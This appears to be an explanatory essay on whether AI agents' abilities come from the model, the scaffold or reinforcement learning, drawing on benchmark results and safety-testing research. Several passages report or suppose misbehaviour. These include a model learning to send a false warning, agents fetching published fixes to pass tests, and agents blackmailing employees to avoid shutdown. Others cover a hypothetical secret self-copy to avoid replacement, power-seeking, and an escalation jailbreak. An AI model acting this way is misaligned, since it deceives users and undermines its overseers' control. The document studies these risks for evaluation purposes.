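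In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

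| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings. At maximum effort in both scaffolds, the gap is 36 points. ARC Prize gives no margins of error, and Astra oddly did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 35 points in every row.

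The Provider Adapter mainly stops the model from losing what it has already worked out, and contains no strategy for the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion. In both cases the scaffold supplied memory to a model that could already plan.

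Other scaffolds contain part of the solution. ARC Prize hired researchers to write scaffolds while looking at three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a scaffold and 97.1% with it, while on another game it scored 0% both times. The researchers had evidently done some of the planning for the first game when they wrote the scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, but not scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark.

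Scaffolds have made less difference in METR's tests of software work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures an agent's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a basic ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals to pick the best.

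METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling its results at random many times and repeating the comparison on each sample. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test may be a little unfair to the commercial products, which people mostly use interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. METR also suspected that Claude Code needed a larger token budget, but quadrupling it barely changed the result.

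The team behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found a much larger effect. Its CORE-Bench test gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce certain results. The team had run every model in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, until an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, submitted runs in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account from December 2025, compares four models:

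| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The test has only 45 tasks, and the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists a single run for each of these agents. Opus 4.1's drop of nine points amounts to four tasks and could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain is 16 tasks, which is hard to explain that way. (Its score later rose to 95% when the team corrected grading errors, but that had nothing to do with the scaffold.)

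The team's two possible explanations are that Anthropic tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR's result favours the second, since Opus 4.5 did as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code, although METR used different tasks.

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for agents to fix, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The largest of several differences is usually partly due to chance, so these figures can easily overstate the scaffold's effect. Other parts of the setup also affect scores. On another coding benchmark, Anthropic found a six-point gap between the test machines with the most and the least computing resources.

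Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated runs to measure how much results vary by chance. They tested seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and the roughly 100-line mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On up to 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

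Some pairings of model and scaffold did unusually well or badly. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds. When a reply reached its maximum length, OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks and almost the same on the easier ones.

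Scaffolds matter more when the model has little room for memory. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a coding agent to about 20,000 tokens of context. A version of the scaffold that shortened old tool outputs and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled completed 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the ordinary version. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 also came from better memory. Once a scaffold has removed a bottleneck like this, a more elaborate one may have little left to improve except token use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds with two models and found success rates within eight points of each other, but a 40-fold gap in tokens used per solved task.

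### Several models in one scaffold

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. The comparable score for Astra, in September, was 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different models using different scaffolds.

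The scoring rule makes the size of this rise hard to interpret. ARC Prize stops a run after five times the baseline number of actions, so completing a level just inside the limit earns 4%. Opus 4.6, with a total of 0.50%, therefore completed almost nothing. A score of 63% could come from completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from completing fewer levels more efficiently.

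The comparison also assumes that ARC Prize's software didn't change in an important way between March and September. And it doesn't fully isolate the model, because a company can run its own tools behind the interface that ARC Prize uses to access the model.

Some of the rise may come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ability gained from similar games would still be in the model, but it would be narrower than the score suggests.

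The model also had a large effect in Liu and Han's coding results. In mini-SWE-agent, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 15 and 13 of the 45 hardest tasks in two runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37. For any one model, the largest average gap between two scaffolds was six or seven tasks.

The model's measured effect depends on which models the researchers include. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. If the researchers had added a chat model from 2023, the percentage explained by models would have risen.

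These experiments also can't separate the predictor's contribution from the planner's, because in language-model agents most of the planning happens inside the model. A new model may forecast better, plan better or both. To measure the two functions separately, researchers need a system whose planner is separate code.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, is such a system. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its planner is a tree search, which uses those outputs to explore promising continuations and then plays the move it has explored most. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) also had the network play without the search, choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability.

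They rated both versions on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected result. A player who is $D$ points weaker should win a share of games equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent wins about 24% of games. The network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185, a gap of 2,130 points. At that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000. This figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has played that many games, but the search clearly made the program much stronger.

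The network alone had a rating close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and its developers adjusted the network to predict which moves the search would choose. The comparison therefore removes the search from play but not from training. A network that had never learned from any search would presumably have been much weaker.

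Search suits Go because the program knows the rules exactly and can try thousands of continuations before choosing a move. An agent that emails a customer can't take the email back and try another, so it has to rely on the model's forecast of the reply. The benefit of extra selection is also less clear for language models. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, which chooses among proposed actions, but Opus 4.5 does better in the plain loop.

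### Dividing the credit

The CORE-Bench results show that nobody can give a single figure for the model's share, because the effect of changing the model depends on the scaffold. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 reduced the number of tasks solved from 23 to 19 out of 45 in the CORE-Agent scaffold, but raised it from 19 to 35 in Claude Code.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, uses a standard statistical formula to separate these effects:

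$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{y}_{mh\sigma}$ is the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on run $\sigma$, and $\mu$ is the average of all scores. The model adds $\alpha_m$, the scaffold adds $\beta_h$, their pairing adds $\gamma_{mh}$, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the variation between runs. In the CORE-Bench example, the average is 24 tasks, Opus 4.5 adds 3, Claude Code adds 3 and their pairing adds 5, for a score of 35.

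Across the four scores, the model and the scaffold each explain 21% of the variation, and the pairing of the two explains 58%. Each score comes from a single run, so the 58% includes some luck. *MedicalHarness* counts the pairing as part of the scaffold's share, which would come to 79% here, but one could equally count it toward the model's share, which would then also be 79%.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the effect of pairing the model with the scaffold equally between them. It adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes. Suppose an agent scores 60 on a test, the model alone scores 10, and the score is 0 with the scaffold alone or with neither.

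| Order | Points added by the model | Points added by the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 10 | 50 |
| Scaffold first | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The model gets credit for 35 of the agent's 60 points and the scaffold for the other 25. If we instead credited each part with the points the agent would lose without it, the model would get 60 and the scaffold 50, for a total of 110, which is more than the agent scored.

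The Shapley values depend on what counts as the model alone. If the test let the bare model keep notes and the model scored 40 instead of 10, it would get 50 points of credit and the scaffold would get 10, even though the finished agent would be the same.

A component's share of the credit for an agent's ability also doesn't show how hard that component is to replace. If the company that runs this agent loses its scaffold and downloads a free one that brings the score back to 58, it loses only 2 points, although the scaffold's Shapley value was 25. If it loses the model instead, and the best replacement it can find scores 20 in the same scaffold, it loses 40 points. Once somebody publishes an equally good model, that loss falls to zero, but the model's Shapley value is still 35. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous agent out of other people's hands therefore needs to know what substitutes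 those people could get, which the Shapley value doesn't measure.

### What the scores imply about risk

A safety test in a poor scaffold can badly understate what a model can do. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. A test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack could understate its ability in the same way if the scaffold discards the model's reasoning between steps. Testers therefore need to use good scaffolds and test again when better ones appear.

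The coding results also suggest that keeping commercial scaffolds secret would offer little protection, because the free mini-SWE-agent did nearly as well. Removing a single tool may not help much either. When Liu and Han took away Claude Code's shell, the tool for running commands, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. These findings are about repairing software and may not hold for other work.

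None of these scores measures propensity. The agents in Liu and Han's early runs had internet access, and in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published repair from GitHub. The benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code, so a copied repair would pass as readily as an original one. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

Evaluators judging risk therefore need other evidence. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also read the model's reasoning and used information from OpenAI about the model's training and affordances. It concluded that, if trends held, further development over the next six months would pose low risk of the kinds it examined, but that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

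## Reinforcement learning that trains predictor and planner together

AIXI and AlphaGo Zero each have a planner that is separate from the predictor. Developers of the newest language-model agents instead train the model itself to act, using reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The same parameters then predict outcomes and choose actions, so nobody can remove the planner by deleting a separate program.

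### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, whereas next-word training uses existing text. The developer puts the model in a scaffold with tools and gives it a task, such as repairing a program. The model acts until it marks the task finished or runs out of steps. Software scores the result, for example by running tests on the repaired program, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer repeats this over many tasks.

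Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the aim as maximising $J(\theta)$, the average score that a model with parameters $\theta$ earns on the training tasks. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

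Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token the model wrote, and $s_t$ is everything in its context before that token, including tool outputs. The model gave the token probability $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, and the gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. The update pushes the probability of every token in the attempt up if $A$ is positive and down if it is negative.

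Some methods train a second network to estimate the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If $G$ attempts score $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the company with the email program trains a model on simulated customers. An attempt scores 1 if the customer renews and 0 otherwise. The model makes four attempts with the same customer:

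| Attempt | What the model does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends a plain reminder | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Offers help with the software | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Compares the price with a competitor's | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Warns falsely that the customer's files will disappear | 1 | +1.73 |

The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. If these were the only four approaches and each started with a probability of 25%, one update with a step size of 1 would raise the probability of the false warning to about 37% and lower each of the others to about 21%. Developers use much smaller steps but take many of them. Nobody in this example asked the model to lie, and the score doesn't measure whether it did.

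The score applies to the whole attempt. If the model looked up the customer's postcode for no reason in the fourth attempt, the update makes that more likely too. The effect of a pointless step averages out only over many attempts, because it appears in failures about as often as in successes.

Developers also limit how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Yue and colleagues describe a rule that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it has grown by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 10% has no incentive pushing it above 12% during training on that batch.

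The scoring can favour how the model works as well as the result it reaches. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the announcement of a research agent, step $i$ of a successful attempt with $T$ steps receives a reward of $r\gamma^{T-i}$, where $r$ is the reward for success and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $r$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the first step receives 0.63 in a ten-step success and 0.14 in a forty-step one, so the model learns to finish in fewer steps.

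If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success in only 0.8% of groups of eight. This training therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally.

### What moved out of the scaffold

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (February 2025) describes an agent that the company trained with the same methods as o1, on tasks requiring a web browser and Python. OpenAI reports that the model learned to plan a search over many steps, backtrack, and react to what it found. The accompanying safety document, *Deep research*, adds that the model learned even the basic operations of searching, clicking and scrolling through this training.

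Deep research answered 26.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in more than 100 subjects, compared with 9.1% for o1. It could browse and run code during the test, so the gap doesn't show the effect of training alone. Two months later, OpenAI released o3, for which it used about ten times as much computation in reinforcement learning, according to *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools while reasoning.

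Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reports that its agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. On an average task the agent took 23 reasoning steps and explored over 200 web addresses. The company says its model learned planning, perception and tool use together. In some other systems, programmers assign roles to several agents and write the procedure that connects them, which Moonshot AI says needs frequent revision as models change. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, members of the team behind the agent said that they had not programmed particular ways of using the tools, and that the model discovered its strategies by practising on thousands of virtual machines.

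All of these are developers' descriptions of their own products, but they agree about which work the model took over:

| Function | Typical arrangement in 2023 | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing up a task | BabyAGI's program prompted the model to extend and reorder a to-do list | Kimi K2.5 learned when to create a sub-agent |
| Checking work and changing course | AutoGPT's program had GPT-4 review its own output | Deep research learned to backtrack during a search |
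| Managing memory | The program saved notes and reloaded them | Some models learn to summarise their own history, but software still does much of the work |

Kimi K2.5, a 2026 Moonshot AI model, is the clearest case of a model learning to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the model can choose to create sub-agents and can coordinate up to 100 of them over 1,500 steps. Among the commercial systems the paper examined, only K2.5's developer had publicly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train the coordinating model. Claude Code also has sub-agents, but its documentation doesn't show that Anthropic trained a model to manage them.

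Memory has moved the least from the scaffold into the model. Kimi-Researcher relies on a program that keeps important information and discards unneeded documents, which lets an attempt run for more than 50 rounds instead of about ten. The model learned to work with this program, and a version trained with it took 30% more rounds. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains models to summarise their own past tool use. But Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with better memory software, which suggests that in late 2026 a strong model still depended on its scaffold for memory.

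Programming suits reinforcement learning particularly well because tests can score attempts automatically. A developer can train a coding model in the scaffold it will sell. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, METR's comparison with a plain loop suggests that most of what the model learned carried over to other scaffolds.

### A planner inside a small network

A model that behaves as if it plans may only have learned good reactions to many situations. Researchers have to examine its internal workings to tell the difference. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

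Reinforcement learning trained the network over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no search program or explicit model of the game. Bush and colleagues count such an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

They first looked for the plans. For each square, they trained a simple classifier to read 32 numbers from the corresponding place in the network and predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another classifier predicted the player's own movements. Both did far better than classifiers that saw only the board, so the network already encoded much of what it would do. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, and these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the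 same time. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start.

They then tried to change the network's plans in puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's internal state at squares along the short route, and also added the pattern for a step onto the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the puzzles, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. For routes along which the player pushes a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The interventions on box routes worked less well in the first layer, where the figures were 56.2% and 31.5%.

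The interventions are strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and comes mainly from examples in which it seems to drop a blocked route and find another. The network's layout mirrors the grid, which made the plans easy to find. Bush and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment, and they did not study a language model. But their result shows that a planner doesn't have to be code that someone wrote.

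### Predicting one's own actions

The Sokoban network's plan is a prediction of its own behaviour. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, built an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, on the same idea. AIXI searches through its possible future actions and assumes that it will take the best one at every step. Self-AIXI predicts what it will actually do later, and optimises only the next action:

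$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{a_t} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a_t)$$

The history so far is $h_{<t}$. One predictor, $\xi$, forecasts the environment, and a second, $\zeta$, forecasts the agent's own actions. $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a_t$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The planner is reduced to a single comparison of the available actions.

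Suppose an email agent can open with a discount, which leads to renewal 45% of the time, or with a question. After the question, the chance of renewal is 60% if the second email is good and 20% if it is bad. AIXI assumes it will write the good one, so it asks the question. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will write the good one only half the time, it values the question at 40% and offers the discount. After it has seen itself choose well in such situations, it gives the good email a higher probability. The value of the question rises towards 60%, and the agent asks it once that value passes 45%. Each small improvement in the agent's behaviour is then included in its predictions of itself. Catt and colleagues compare this with game-playing programs like MuZero, whose networks learn from a search, as AlphaGo Zero's did.

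Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but they had to assume that the agent doesn't stay wrong about the situations it avoids. In the example, an agent that never asks the question may never find out that it would follow up well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a pessimistic belief about its own future behaviour traps the agent permanently. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, drop Catt and colleagues' assumption and prove that Self-AIXI can come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour if it sometimes explores at random. Their proof still requires the true answer to be among the hypotheses the agent considers.

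Kim and Lee's own agent directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modeling the environment. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random ones. They prove that it too becomes nearly optimal. In theory, a predictor and one line of code can therefore match an exhaustive planner, provided that the system predicts the results of its own actions and keeps learning from them.

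No computer can run these idealised agents. Catt and colleagues tested an approximation of Self-AIXI in five simple environments. It beat an approximation of AIXI in three and matched it in two.

### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already had, the predictor remains the source of those abilities. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

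In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each problem on 2% of its attempts. The trained model solves the first on 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model 2%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves 92% of the problems at least once on average, and the trained model 50%.

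Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, across several model families and six training algorithms. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. They conclude that the training makes good solutions more frequent without creating new ones, and that some rarer solutions are lost. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the range of problems it could solve.

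With enough attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. In one set of school problems, the base model had answered 25 such questions correctly, and its reasoning was valid in at least one solution to 24 of them. Luck is an unlikely explanation for correct answers in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

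Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without further training. They raise the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power and rescale. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the fourth power turns these into about 61%, 19% and 19%. There are too many possible answers to list, so their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep versions with higher probability under the model. They report results on par with reinforcement learning and sometimes better. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

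These results don't seem to extend to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, using a base model with 4 billion parameters and a version that they trained. Karan and Du's method didn't consistently improve scores on these problems, though it raised scores by two to four points on an easier test. Zhang and colleagues limited all answers to 8,192 tokens, and more of this method's answers ended without a result, so a longer limit might have helped it.

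They then ran both models together. The base model generated the text, except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they used the trained model's token.

| Who writes the solution | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, then the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
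| Base model with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A few choices thus account for most of the gain, and one opening word accounts for about a third of it. This supports the view that the base model already has most of the skill. However, each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and solutions became nearly twice as long. The missing ability may be knowing when to check a result or try another approach, even if that takes very little text. All of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

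The length of training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues used a version from step 460 of their training, and one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832 steps. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or practice in environments with several rounds of action, could produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is plausible because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that first masters easier tasks will sometimes succeed at a task on which the base model almost always fails, and can then learn from those successes.

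Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave an agent with a search tool questions such as what nationality a film's director is, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the starting model solved 77 of 100 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when a task requires a chain of dependent steps.

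The evidence for this is weak. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that the training mainly favoured strategies the starting model already used. They found that it improved how the agent combined its findings more than its choice of what to search for.

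Both sides could be right about long tasks. Suppose a base model takes the right action half the time at each of 20 steps, and a task fails if any step goes wrong. The model completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the agent completes the task 36% of the time. The training has taught it no action that it didn't already take half the time. Yet the base model would need about 700,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and a bank's login page, for example, would lock out an attacker long before then. For someone worried about what the agent can do in practice, the training has added an ability.

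### When the model is the planner

Removing BabyAGI's loop in 2023 left a chat model that was poor at pursuing a task by itself. When a model has been trained as an agent, it keeps its habits of dividing up work, checking it and starting again, even without its scaffold. Anyone who puts the model in another loop can use those habits, which may be why mini-SWE-agent did nearly as well as commercial scaffolds. Removing the scaffold does take away affordances such as the `send` command.

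Reinforcement learning also ends the neutrality between outcomes that LawZero wants in a predictor. A pure predictor bases the false warning's probability on how often such emails occur in similar contexts. In the example with four attempts, that probability rose from 25% to 37% only because the warning brought in a renewal. The 37% doesn't forecast anything, and Bengio and colleagues' rule of consequence invariance forbids exactly this kind of change. Moonshot AI describes its scoring as providing "a constant preference". Unlike AIXI, a trained language model has no separate goal term to reverse, so its developer would have to retrain it and then check whether the old tendency had gone.

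It is less clear how general these preferences are. The formula favours whatever scored well on the training tasks. A model could satisfy it with a collection of habits, such as confirming a fact on a second website, or with an aim that it would also pursue in unfamiliar situations. Trained agents still take their instructions from a prompt, so much of what they learn may be skill at pursuing any goal a user sets. The Sokoban network can't settle this because its goal was always the same. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that Self-AIXI would seek power as a result of pursuing reward and satisfying its curiosity. If so, replacing the search with self-prediction wouldn't make such an agent safer.

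If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, someone who downloads that model may be able to draw them out with fairly modest training, since Zhai and colleagues used only 200 questions. A safety test of the base model should then allow many attempts or include some of this training, because a single attempt would miss most of what the model can do. The planner would supply reliability and the agent's tendencies, including any tendency to deceive.

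If the training mostly adds ability, testing the base model can't show how dangerous the finished agent will be. The training tasks, scoring programs and computation then become scarce inputs too, and OpenAI's tenfold increase in computation for o3 suggests they can be expensive. A rival who obtained only the base model would lack much of what makes the agent capable, which weakens the case that the risk lies mainly in the predictor.

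Under either view, a developer can still separate the two functions in time by saving a copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning. Comparing that copy with the finished agent shows which abilities and tendencies the training changed. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer publishes both versions, as Moonshot AI said in 2025 it planned to do for Kimi-Researcher.

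## Whether a model's safety carries over to agents built on it

Developers often test a model's safety by asking it how it would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers don't justify concluding that an agent built on the model will be safe. That conclusion would follow if the risk lay wholly in the model, because the scaffold somebody later put around it would then make no difference.

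Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise tests in which the tester describes a situation in a few sentences, usually with a list of possible actions, and the model picks one. In one example, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal. Treating the answers as a measure of an agent's safety assumes that they predict what the model will do inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the assumption about scaffolds, which they think other researchers have neglected.

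### Four differences between answering and acting

An agent receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire. If a company is about to replace a model, a tester might want to know whether the model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. In a questionnaire, the tester would tell the model that it will be replaced tomorrow and that it could make a copy of itself, then ask whether it would. An agent working at the company would instead see lunch plans, office chat, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a new version, and would have to work out that it had a choice. This difference matters because models often change their answers even when a tester rephrases a question without changing its meaning. If a model answers that it would copy itself under one wording and that it wouldn't under another, at least one answer is wrong.

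The outputs differ too. A questionnaire lists a few actions to choose from, often with their moral significance stated, while an agent acts through a series of small steps that may each look harmless. Reading a customer's list of files, writing an email and choosing when to send it are each innocent alone, but together they can produce the false warning about those files.

An agent also sees the results of its actions and adapts to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an attack that gradually escalates its requests over a conversation and got GPT-4 to break its rules 56% of the time. They also cite evidence that models make more mistakes when their own earlier replies contain mistakes. Neither problem can show up in a single answer.

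Finally, the scaffold's prompts and memory change how the model processes information, so an agent's actions may depend on a note it wrote days earlier. These changes can make an agent safer or more dangerous. For example, training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer has made them better at resisting harmful requests. The argument is therefore that a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to how safely an agent built on it will behave.

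### How strong the evidence is

Much of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about capability. In one experiment, a simple scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but an agent that is better at puzzles isn't necessarily more willing to do harm.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried out the same requests as agents, even without a trick prompt to get around their training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that operate a web browser. In a third study, agents with harmless instructions blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. That rate is alarming, but to show that the models acted differently from how they said they would, one would also need to know what the same models said.

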